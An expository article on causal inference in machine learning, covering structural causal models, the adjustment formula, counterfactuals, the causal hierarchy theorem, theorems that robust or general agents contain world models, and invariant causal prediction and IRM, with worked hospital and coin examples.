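# Causal inference in machine learning: reasoning about interventions and measuring causal claims

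## Association, intervention and counterfactual

Causal inference is the study of what happens when someone acts on a system, for example by giving a drug, raising a price or changing an admission rule. Most of statistics and machine learning studies only which quantities go together in data collected without intervening. A model trained on hospital records can accurately predict which patients will recover and still not show whether a different treatment would have changed the outcome. Researchers in causal inference try to state what further knowledge is needed to answer such a question, and then to compute the answer from the data they have.

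Causal inference developed in several fields. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causal paths in 1921. Two years later, the statistician Jerzy Neyman defined the effect of a treatment by comparing the outcomes a unit would have with and without it. Econometricians began writing systems of causal equations in the 1940s, and in the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined equations and diagrams in one theory with its own notation for actions. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare these frameworks and show that much of what a researcher writes in one can be translated into the others.

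A hypothetical hospital illustrates the main ideas. Half of its patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form. Doctors prefer to give the available drug to patients with the severe form.

| Patients | Share who get the drug | Recovery without the drug | Recovery with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Severe | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The drug helps in both rows, but overall 58% of treated patients recover, against 70% of untreated patients. This is because most of the treated patients are severe cases, who are less likely to recover with or without the drug. Out of 1,000 patients, doctors treat 100 mild and 400 severe cases, and 90 + 200 = 290 of those 500 recover. The 500 untreated patients are 400 mild and 100 severe cases, of whom 320 + 30 = 350 recover.

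### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how its direct causes and an independent noise term produce it. With S for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery, the hospital has three:

S = f₁(N₁)
T = f₂(S, N₂)
R = f₃(S, T, N₃)

The noise terms represent factors the model leaves out, such as a doctor's habits in N₂ or a patient's constitution in N₃. Each noise term can be a random number between 0 and 1. A mild patient gets the drug when N₂ is below 0.2, and a severe patient gets it when N₂ is below 0.8. An untreated severe patient recovers when N₃ is below 0.3, and the table's other recovery rates set the thresholds for the other groups. Simulating enough patients with these equations reproduces the table.

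As Wang and colleagues remark, such a system of structural equations looks exactly like a set of regressions. But it also specifies what happens when one equation is replaced with another. The equals sign therefore works like an assignment in a computer program. Severity and treatment produce recovery, and the equation can't be rearranged to make recovery produce either of them.

The causal graph records which variables enter which equation, but not the form of the functions. It is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, here S→T, S→R and T→R. The direct causes of a variable are its causal parents, so the parents of R are S and T. Severity is a confounder of treatment and recovery, meaning a common cause that would make the two correlate even if neither caused the other. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because omitting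 T→R means that the drug has no direct effect on recovery, while including it allows for even a tiny effect.

### From seeing to doing

An intervention, written do(T = 1), sets T to 1 from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the equations, T = 1 replaces T = f₂(S, N₂), and the other two equations stay the same. In the graph, the arrow S→T disappears. A randomised trial physically performs the same operation by replacing the doctor's judgement with a coin toss.

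Modeling an intervention this way assumes that the other equations stay the same, an assumption econometricians call autonomy. It can fail when a treatment changes how patients behave or report their outcome in ways the model leaves out, as Wang and colleagues mention. Intervening on T then changes the equation for R.

The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one:

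P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) − P(R = 1 | do(T = 0))

To compute it from the hospital's records, start with the way the equations generate those records. The probability of any combination of severity, treatment and recovery is a product with one factor per equation, P(s) × P(t | s) × P(r | s, t). The middle factor describes how doctors choose. An intervention on T abolishes that choice, so the factor drops out and leaves P(s) × P(r | s, t). Summing over the two grades of severity gives the adjustment formula:

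P(R = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(S = s) × P(R = 1 | T = t, S = s)

With everyone treated, recovery is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. With no one treated it is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The average treatment effect is a gain of 15 percentage points, where the raw comparison showed a loss of 12. (That 70% is also the recovery rate of the patients who in fact went untreated is a coincidence of the numbers.)

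The raw comparison uses the same recovery rates but weights them by P(S = s | T = t), the make-up of the group that happened to get that treatment, instead of P(S = s), the make-up of the whole population. The treated are 20% mild and 80% severe, so their raw recovery rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Epidemiologists were already using adjustment in the 1840s under the name of direct standardisation.

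Pearl's back-door criterion is a newer rule for deciding which variables to adjust for. It has two conditions. The chosen variables must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, such as T←S→R, and none of them may be an effect of the treatment. The second condition is easy to forget, but ignoring it could lead the hospital to the wrong decision. Suppose that staff recorded severity a week after the doctors' decision, that the drug influences severity, and that the choice of whom to treat was effectively random. The arrow between treatment and severity now runs T→S. The table is the same, but there is no longer a confounder to adjust for, so the raw figures are correct: treating everyone gives 58%, treating no one gives 70%, and the drug does harm on average because it makes so many cases severe. The hospital therefore can't decide whether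 to use the drug from the table alone, because the table doesn't show when severity was recorded.

The reversal can also make a drug that is harmful on average look beneficial. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) construct a population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did. In their model, the drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and hurts the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients show. The doctors are choosing well, but treating everyone on the basis of their results would lower survival.

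### Counterfactuals

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, often called the "ladder of causation". Association concerns what to expect given an observation, such as how often treated patients recover. Intervention concerns the result of an action, such as how many patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the same case had something been different. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions typically concern future outcomes, while counterfactual questions concern past events.

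Interventional and counterfactual effects are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues borrow an example to separate them. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of choosing heads or tails is zero, because both have the same expected winnings. But the counterfactual effect is $10,000, because given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won.

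We can now ask whether a severe patient in the hospital who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with the drug. In the model above, untreated severe patients recover when N₃ is below 0.3, so this patient's N₃ is between 0.3 and 1. We keep that range because the patient is the same, and replace the treatment equation with T = 1. Treated severe patients recover when N₃ is below 0.5, so this patient would have recovered if N₃ was between 0.3 and 0.5. Within the patient's range, the probability of this is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

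If we change the model so that treated severe patients recover when N₃ is above 0.5 instead of below it, half of them still recover. Every figure in the table stays the same, as would the result of any randomised trial on these variables. But the patient would now have recovered with N₃ anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the probability rises from about 29% to 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. These are the lowest and highest probabilities that fit the hospital's figures, and more data of the same kind cannot narrow the range. If we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it, the probability is about 29%.

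Bareinboim and colleagues give an even starker pair of models, in both of which a trial finds no effect. A patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have died without it under one model, but would certainly have lived under the other. They also prove that such gaps between the levels are normal.

### Identification and estimation

Inferring a causal quantity from data takes two separate steps. The first, identification, is showing that the quantity can be computed from the available kind of data under stated assumptions. The second, estimation, is computing it from a finite sample.

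The derivation of the adjustment formula was an identification argument. It relied on the graph and used exact probabilities, as if the hospital had infinitely many patients. When identification fails, more observational data will not help. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two models that have the same graph, in which the treatment and outcome share a hidden common cause. The models produce identical observational data, but if everyone is given the treatment, the probability of a positive outcome is 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other.

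Researchers use Pearl's do-calculus to work out which effects observational data can determine for a given graph. It has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). One adds or drops an observation, another swaps an action for an observation, and the third adds or drops an action. Each is valid only when certain variables are independent in a version of the graph with some arrows removed. For the hospital, the calculation starts by splitting recovery under do(T = t) by severity. Treatment does not change how severe a case was beforehand, so P(s | do(t)) becomes P(s). Among patients of equal severity, those whom doctors chose to treat respond as they would if the treatment were imposed, so P(r | do(t), s) becomes P(r | t, s). The result is the adjustment formula. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that if the graph and the observational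 distribution determine an effect, some sequence of the rules leads to a formula for it. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm this but show that it does not extend to all kinds of data. When the data consist of arbitrary fragments, such as tables that each cover only two of four variables, the fragments can determine an answer that no sequence of the rules will reach.

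Many statisticians, economists and epidemiologists express the same quantities without graphs. They give each patient two potential outcomes, R(1) with the drug and R(0) without it, and write the average treatment effect as the mean of R(1) − R(0). Hernán and Robins (2020) introduce the idea in their textbook *Causal Inference* with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If we somehow knew that he would have lived without the transplant, we would say that it killed him. But we see only one of his two outcomes. Individual effects therefore generally can't be determined, although average effects may be. In a structural causal model, R(t) is f₃(S, t, N₃), the value that the equation for R gives when the treatment is set to t. Adjusting for severity is then valid if, among patients of equal severity, who gets the drug is independent of each potential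 outcome.

The notation also relies on two assumptions that are easy to overlook. First, the treatment must be well defined. A standard example of one that isn't is obesity as a cause of heart disease, because people can stop being obese in many ways, with different consequences for the heart. Second, one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome, an assumption that fails for most vaccines.

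With 1,000 patients, putting the observed recovery rates into the adjustment formula gives an estimated effect of about 15 points, with a standard error of roughly 3. A researcher can also weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they got. A treated mild patient then counts five times (1/0.2) and a treated severe patient 1.25 times (1/0.8). The 90 recoveries among treated mild patients count as 450 and the 200 among treated severe patients as 250, so the recovery rate is again 700 in 1,000, or 70%. Both methods need some treated and some untreated patients in every group. If doctors had treated all the severe cases, there would be no data on how such patients fare without the drug. The choice of method hardly matters with two grades of severity, but it matters a great deal with hundreds of measured characteristics, which is where machine learning is most useful.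 Machine learning cannot correct a wrong graph, and neither can more data. Even with ten million patients, the raw comparison, which ignores severity, would give a very precise estimate of a 12-point loss.

### Graphs that fit the same data

So far the graph has come from knowledge of how hospitals work. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer it from data, most often by finding which variables stop being related once the value of some other variable is known (conditional independence).

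The chain X→Y→Z and the fork X←Y→Z both imply that X and Z are independent given Y, and neither implies any other independence. In the chain, X affects Z only through Y, so X adds no information about Z once Y is known. In the fork, X and Z are correlated only because Y affects both, so knowing Y again removes the correlation. The chain's joint distribution factors as P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | y), and the fork's as P(y) × P(x | y) × P(z | y). The first two factors multiply to P(x, y) in both cases, so either graph can produce any distribution that the other can.

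The chain and the fork still predict different effects of interventions. If the first variable in each graph is a fair coin toss and every arrow copies a value with a 10% chance of error, both graphs produce the same distribution of observed data. But setting X to 1 makes Z equal 1 in 82% of cases under the chain, while under the fork it leaves that share at 50%.

Causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, and observational data alone cannot distinguish between them without further assumptions. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain X←Y←Z all belong to one class. The collider X→Y←Z belongs to a different class because X and Z start out independent and become dependent once Y is known. For example, if either of two unrelated faults can stop a car, ruling out one fault in a stopped car makes the other more likely. The hospital example is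 harder because all three variables are linked, so the graph implies no independences. All six orderings of severity, treatment and recovery therefore fit the table equally well, including the one in which the drug helps and the one in which it harms.

One of the two main assumptions in causal discovery is that there are no hidden confounders, meaning that every common cause of two recorded variables is also recorded. If the doctors also noticed how frail a patient was and nobody wrote it down, the 15-point estimate would be wrong by an unknown amount, and a discovery method might draw an arrow between two variables that only share a cause.

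The other assumption, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. If the doctors had treated one third of the mild patients and two thirds of the severe ones, treated and untreated patients would both have recovered at a rate of 63.3%, because the doctors' preference for treating severe cases would have exactly offset the benefit of the drug. Treatment and recovery would be independent overall but dependent within each grade of severity. A collider produces the same pattern, so a method that relied on faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the drug and the recovery both cause the severity of the disease.

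The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would have zero probability if nature drew the probabilities at random. Wang and colleagues caution that near-cancellations are not as rare. For example, with treatment rates of 30% and 70%, the hospital's two recovery rates would be 62% and 65%, a gap no larger than the sampling error in 1,000 patients. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) points out that faithfulness is untestable, and argues that the field treats it as fundamental largely by convention, although other equally untestable conditions would also identify the equivalence class.

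Stronger assumptions can sometimes select a single graph from the class. For example, if every effect is linear and the noise is not normally distributed, comparing regressions in both directions can show which way each arrow points. Regressing the effect on the cause leaves errors that are independent of the cause, while regressing the cause on the effect leaves errors that depend on the effect. With normally distributed noise, the errors are independent in both directions, so the comparison cannot identify the cause. Even where the method applies, Wang and colleagues would treat additive-noise models as approximations, because real causal paths usually run through unmeasured intermediate steps, and omitting those steps in nonlinear systems generally destroys the additive form.

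## Why an accurate predictor can be wrong about interventions

Prediction has the same limit as causal discovery, because several causal models can fit the same data yet imply different effects for the same action. A predictor that fits the data perfectly may therefore be wrong about what an action would do.

Training rewards a model for matching the observed distribution. In ordinary supervised learning, a program searches for the predictor f with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how far the prediction f(x) falls from the true y. With unlimited examples, that average is

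Σ P(x, y) × loss(f(x), y)

This sum doesn't depend on how x and y came about, so if two causal models produce the same P(x, y), every predictor has the same expected loss under both. Testing the predictor on new examples from the same source can't distinguish the two models, because the test estimates the same sum.

The other premise is that different causal models can share a distribution, as the chain and the fork did. A single coin gives a simpler proof. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies it, while in model B, Y is the coin and X copies it.

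| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | X = coin, Y = X | Y = coin, X = Y |
| Observed pairs (X, Y) | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) | half (0, 0), half (1, 1) |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 1 | 0.5 |

The rule "Y equals X" predicts Y perfectly in both models. If someone sets X to 1 by hand, Y is always 1 in model A because it copies X. In model B, the intervention replaces the equation for X but doesn't affect the coin, so Y is 1 only half the time. A barometer works like model B, since its needle predicts the weather but moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

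Accuracy alone therefore can't settle an interventional question. The accurate predictor may happen to be right about the action, as it is in model A, but its accuracy is no evidence of that. Someone who only wants to forecast Y, and will never touch X, can ignore the difference. (Whether better prediction improves the estimate of an effect that other assumptions have already identified is a separate question.)

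Two variables can also be uncorrelated even though intervening on one changes the other, as an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In it, X is 1 if two fair coin tosses match and 0 otherwise. Y equals the first coin, except that Y is also 1 when X is 1, the first coin is 0 and the second is 1. Without intervention, this exception never occurs, because X is 1 only when the coins match, and X and Y are statistically independent. Setting X to 1 regardless of the coins triggers the exception a quarter of the time and raises the probability that Y is 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

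### What experiments leave open

Experiments can distinguish model A from model B, but they cannot distinguish some other pairs of models. Let U be a fair coin flip independent of X, and compare the equations Y = U and Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Whatever value an experimenter gives X, Y is 1 half the time under both equations, so the two models agree on every intervention on X.

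The two models imply different counterfactual outcomes for every individual. Changing X would have made no difference to anyone under Y = U, but it would have reversed everyone's outcome under Y = X xor U. If X is treatment and Y is survival, these are in effect the two models behind the earlier case of the patient who took a treatment and died.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that these pairs of models are typical, in a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. It covers structural causal models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and it allows hidden common causes. For a given model, a higher level of the ladder "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. Lower-level data would then be enough to answer all the higher-level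 questions. They proved that this almost never happens.

"Almost never" here means with probability zero. Bareinboim and colleagues group together all models that agree on all three levels and represent each group as a point in a space of probabilities. The points where any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero, just as a line drawn on a square has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has zero probability of being one of the exceptions.

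For every true model, there is a rival model that fits the same observational data but predicts a different result for some intervention. If some variables in the true model affect others, a rival can reproduce the data with one hidden variable that drives all the observed variables, none of which affects any other. If the true model contains no effects, a rival can add one that doesn't show in the observational data, as in the example with two matching coins.

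All the exceptions therefore lie between intervention and counterfactual, and model A is one of them. An experimenter who finds that Y always equals the value given to X also knows what would have happened in each individual case. Such deterministic mechanisms have zero volume in the space of models, but they are common in the world, especially in machines, so the theorem is a poor guide to how often an engineer will meet one.

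Causal inference is still possible despite the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. The theorem applies only to someone who has data from a lower level and no other knowledge. The adjustment formula can turn hospital records into an average treatment effect because the causal graph supplies information the records lack. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes two ways of defending such added assumptions. Researchers may appeal to expert knowledge, or they may argue that an assumption rules out only a negligible part of all possible models. They usually defend faithfulness in the second way.

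### Agents that adapt to new environments

The coin argument concerns a predictor that stays in one environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

In this setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The environment changes through local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or swapping 0 and 1. It can also change through mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another otherwise.

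Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has an optimal policy for every such mixture, one can reconstruct from those policies alone the causal graph of all the variables that influence the utility, together with their joint distribution. If the agent instead has some small regret δ, the reconstructed probabilities have errors that grow in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing from the graph. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

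The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent must guess Y without seeing anything and earns one point for a correct guess. The unknown quantity is p, the probability that Y is 0 when someone sets X to 0. Consider a mixture in which someone sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. Y is then 0 with probability q × p, so the best guess switches from 1 to 0 when q × p passes 1/2. If the agent switches at some value of q, then p = 1/(2q). In model A the agent switches at q = 1/2, so p is 1. In model B it guesses 1 for every q below 1 and is indifferent at q = 1, so p is 1/2. The agent's guesses thus reveal which way the arrow runs, although no record of the coin could. (If p is below 1/2, the same method works with Y set to 0 instead of 1.)

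With more variables, the procedure fixes all but one and checks which of the fixed variables affect the remaining one. It starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains intuitively that to control the utility under any disturbance, an agent has to know how the utility's causal parents affect it, how their parents affect them, and so on upstream. Regret makes the results less precise because an imperfect agent may switch decisions slightly too early or too late.

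The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. This is true of most classification tasks but not of a robot moving through a room.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. Otherwise an agent could succeed while knowing nothing about it.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function, and the list of variables includes every common cause. The agent itself need not observe them all.
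- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on every one of these variables.

The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, in the same sense as before. An exception is an environment where one variable changes how widely another varies but never changes the expected utility, so the agent's policy would never react to the first variable.

The last of these assumptions is by far the most demanding. A classifier that does well in three new hospitals falls far short of meeting it, although Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the first assumption and proves a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

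This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a list of good policies for every intervention is already interventional information. Surprisingly, knowing how a single decision changes across those interventions is enough to answer every interventional question about the variables upstream of the utility.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. To decide well under all shifts, an algorithm must learn the direction of the arrow between X and Y, which ordinary records of X and Y can't in general reveal. Unlabelled data from the new environments might help. For example, if the distribution of X changes after an intervention on Y, then Y affects X.

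### Agents that pursue new goals

An agent can also be general by achieving many goals in one familiar environment. The idea that good control requires a model goes back to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, but the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more informative result.

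Their agent moves between a finite number of states, which it observes fully. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state stays fixed over time. Its goals can involve up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine each transition probability P to within

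√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability P = 0.5, an optimal agent with goals of up to 51 steps gives an error of at most 0.1. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as an optimal one, the bound rises to about 0.14. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound for the optimal agent is about 0.02, twice the probability, so even a very capable agent may have a poor model of rare events.

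The proof again uses a switching point. The agent must choose between two goals: getting a certain result from an action at most k times in n attempts, or getting it more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals indicates how often it should expect the result. But an agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no model of how often results occur. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

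A further test of the method used a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still had low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had mastered.

A model that gives only transition probabilities contains less causal information than an adaptable agent needs. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y. The transition probabilities let the agent plan perfectly, but almost any set of them is compatible with two causal structures within the same step, one where X causes Y and one where Y causes X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

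Three papers from 2026 extend these results. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that regret is low on average, and allows agents that act partly at random. It shows that an agent that can't see the whole state must keep a memory that separates histories with different likely futures if it is to achieve low regret. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that simpler goals, each combining only two alternatives, are enough. The earlier proofs recover the model by giving the agent an explicit label for each task or environment and seeing how its policy changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats this as a limitation and removes the label, so the agent sees only its own past and must store any knowledge of the world in memory.

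Nayebi also states two limits. An agent can be optimal on all the test goals without knowing any counterfactuals, because the transition probabilities don't determine them. And no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its goals never test.

### Learning about interventions from passive data

The argument about prediction often comes with the stronger claim that a system trained on passive data (data it had no part in producing) can never learn about interventions. Pearl (2018) presented seven tasks as beyond the reach of "associational learning systems". *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as arguing that a system which only optimises some property of the observed data, however sophisticated that property is, remains at the level of association.

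Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Better Think Thrice* that language models trained only on factual questions can't generalise to counterfactual ones. Yet their method improves accuracy on counterfactual questions without further training, by resampling a model's answers until they pass a consistency check. The models must therefore have been able to answer some of those questions already.

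The strong claim assumes that passive data are always observational. Data are passive if the learner only receives them, but whether they are observational depends on how the values arose. Lampinen and colleagues note that the results in a scientific paper don't become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

Suppose the text generated under each coin model includes reports such as "I set X to 1, and Y came up 0". Training still rewards only a match with the observed distribution, but the two models now produce different text. In model A, every report of setting X to 1 ends with Y at 1, and in model B only half of them do. A program that predicts the next word perfectly will continue "I set X to 1, and Y came up" with the right frequencies, which answer the interventional question. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the text contains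 the results of interventions. Relying on these frequencies requires the further assumptions that the writers really set X from outside, reported the result truthfully and did not leave out disappointing results. The "causal parrots" dispute is about whether actual language models reason from such reports or only repeat them.

Reports of experiments on one system don't directly help with a new one, but a learner can pick up from them how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent purely by imitation, on records of an expert that first intervened on each of five variables, A to E, and then used the results to maximise one of them. The causal graph changed from episode to episode, but in the training records D never affected E, even indirectly. They tested the agent on graphs in which the strongest influence on E ran through D. It did its own experiments, discovered the new link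 and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations or on repeating the most successful experiment. Follow-up tests confirmed that the agent had to intervene in the new system, not just observe it.

A similar result held for a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word. The model played a game in which it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the three features. The model could generalise to the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

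These experiments show that passive training can teach a system to find causes, but not that it usually does. The causal graphs were small and had no cycles, and the expert's demonstrations were designed to be informative. Imitation can also fail when the expert knows something that the records omit, a problem that Ortega and colleagues analysed in earlier work. Suppose doctors treat patients who look severely ill but don't record how ill they look. A system trained on their records learns that treatment is a sign of severe illness. When it later chooses a treatment itself, it may wrongly take its own choice as evidence that the patient is severely ill.

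A system that can act can also generate its own interventional data. To tell model A from model B, it can set X to 1 ten times. If Y is 1 every time, model B is an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin would give that result with probability 1/1,024. The experiment works because nothing that influences Y also influences the agent's choice of X. If the agent looked at the coin before choosing X, it would be collecting observational data, even though it was acting.

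## Finding causes by what stays the same across environments

A researcher who cannot intervene on a system may still have data from several environments, such as hospitals or states, whose data distributions differ. If the environments differ because something changed a few of the variables, comparing them can provide some of the causal evidence that an experiment would, even when nobody knows which variables changed.

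Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients and the same drug as the one described earlier, but its doctors treat half of the mild cases and half of the severe ones. Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones in the first hospital, by 12 percentage points, but more often in the second, by 15 points. Only the treatment equation differs between the hospitals, so recovery depends on its causal parents, severity and treatment, in the same way in both. For example, a severe patient who gets the drug has a 50% chance of recovery in either hospital.

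In general, the distribution of Y given its causal parents stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nothing changes the equation for Y. This is the autonomy assumption again. Here researchers use it in reverse, inferring the parents of Y from what stays the same rather than deriving what stays the same from a graph.

The principle fails when an intervention acts on Y itself. If the second hospital counted every patient discharged within a week as recovered, the recovery equation would change. The principle can also fail when Y has a hidden cause, unless that cause is unrelated to the measured parents and has the same distribution in every environment, so that it acts as part of the noise. For example, if the second hospital's patients were frailer and nobody recorded frailty, recovery rates there would be lower in every group.

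A hidden confounder of Y and one of Y's parents can make regression weights differ between environments, even if the confounder's distribution stays the same. Let H be a hidden variable with variance 1, and let X = H + noise and Y = X + H. Regressing Y on X gives a weight of 1.5 when the noise in X has variance 1, and 1.25 when it has variance 3. The true effect of X on Y is 1 in both cases.

### Testing every set of features

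Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the principle into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same weights and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
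3. Report only the features that appear in every subset kept.

One version of the test fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

For example, let X1 cause Y and let Y cause X2, with Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of X1 is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the four possible subsets give these results:

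| Features | Weights in the first environment | Weights in the second | Mean squared errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | Reject |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Keep |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Reject |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Keep |

X1 is the only feature in both of the remaining subsets, so the procedure correctly reports X1 alone. The pair passes the test because the equations for Y and X2 are the same in both environments. A third environment with a different equation for X2 would rule the pair out.

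If the true parents of Y satisfy the invariance assumption and each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every feature the procedure reports is a causal parent of Y. This is because the true set of parents is accepted with probability at least 1 − α, and when it is, the intersection of the accepted subsets can't contain anything outside it. Only this one test has to be right, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of subsets. It also doesn't require faithfulness or knowledge of which variables changed between environments.

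The guarantee covers false inclusions, but the procedure can still miss true causes. If there is only one environment, the empty subset always passes and the procedure reports no causes. The same happens in the example if the environments differ only in the noise of X2, because the distribution of Y is then the same in both. The environments generally have to change the causes of Y for the procedure to find them. Peters and colleagues proved that in linear models with normally distributed noise, the procedure can identify all the parents of Y if there is a separate intervention on every other variable, and each intervention sets its variable to a value other than its usual mean.

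In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, the procedure kept its rate of false inclusions below the guaranteed 5%, while the error rates of all the other methods reached 40% or more. However, it often reported too few causes. It was the best method for recovering the exact set of direct causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

When the invariance assumption is false, the procedure may reject every subset and report nothing, so it makes no false causal claim. It may also keep a wrong subset. Peters and colleagues showed that even then, under some further assumptions, the features it reports are direct or indirect causes of Y, not its effects. If there is a hidden confounder whose distribution stays fixed, they suggest looking for a weight γ that gives Y − γX the same distribution in every environment, instead of running a regression.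 In the example with H, Y − γX equals H in both environments when γ has its true value of 1. But a brute-force search for the weights takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Even without hidden confounders, testing every subset of p features takes 2ᵖ tests, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Researchers can reduce the number of tests by first choosing a few promising candidates with an ordinary predictive method. For a dataset on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues chose ten candidate causes per gene and tested subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets per gene. If this first step drops a true parent, the guarantee no longer holds. If the probability of dropping one is at most α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

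### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes sense only if the recorded features are themselves possible causes. The pixels of a photograph are not, since no single pixel makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method (IRM) that learns the features as well. A function Φ turns the raw input into features, and a final predictor w turns the features into a prediction. Writing Rₑ for the risk, or average loss, in environment e, the objective is

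minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
such that w minimises Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all w′, for every environment e.

The problem has two levels. The outer level optimizes Φ and w for overall prediction, and the inner level requires that no other w, applied to the same features, would predict better in any single environment.

The standard linear example from their paper shows the effect of this requirement. X1 has variance s², Y is X1 plus noise of variance s², and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. Because s² depends on the environment, the noise in Y varies too, unlike in the earlier example.

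Regression on both features gives X1 a weight of 1/(s² + 1) and X2 a weight of s²/(s² + 1). With s² = 1 both weights are 0.5, and with s² = 4 they are 0.2 and 0.8, because X1 predicts Y less accurately when Y is noisier. Regression on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 for every s². A representation that keeps only X1 therefore satisfies the constraint, and one that keeps both features does not.

Ignoring X2 makes the predictions worse in familiar conditions. With s² = 1, the mean squared error is 0.5 for the two-feature model and 1 for the causal one. But suppose X2 becomes −Y plus noise at test time. If N₁ is the noise in Y and N₂ is the noise in X2, the two-feature model misses Y by X1 + 1.5N₁ − 0.5N₂. Its mean squared error rises to 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, while the causal model's stays at 1.

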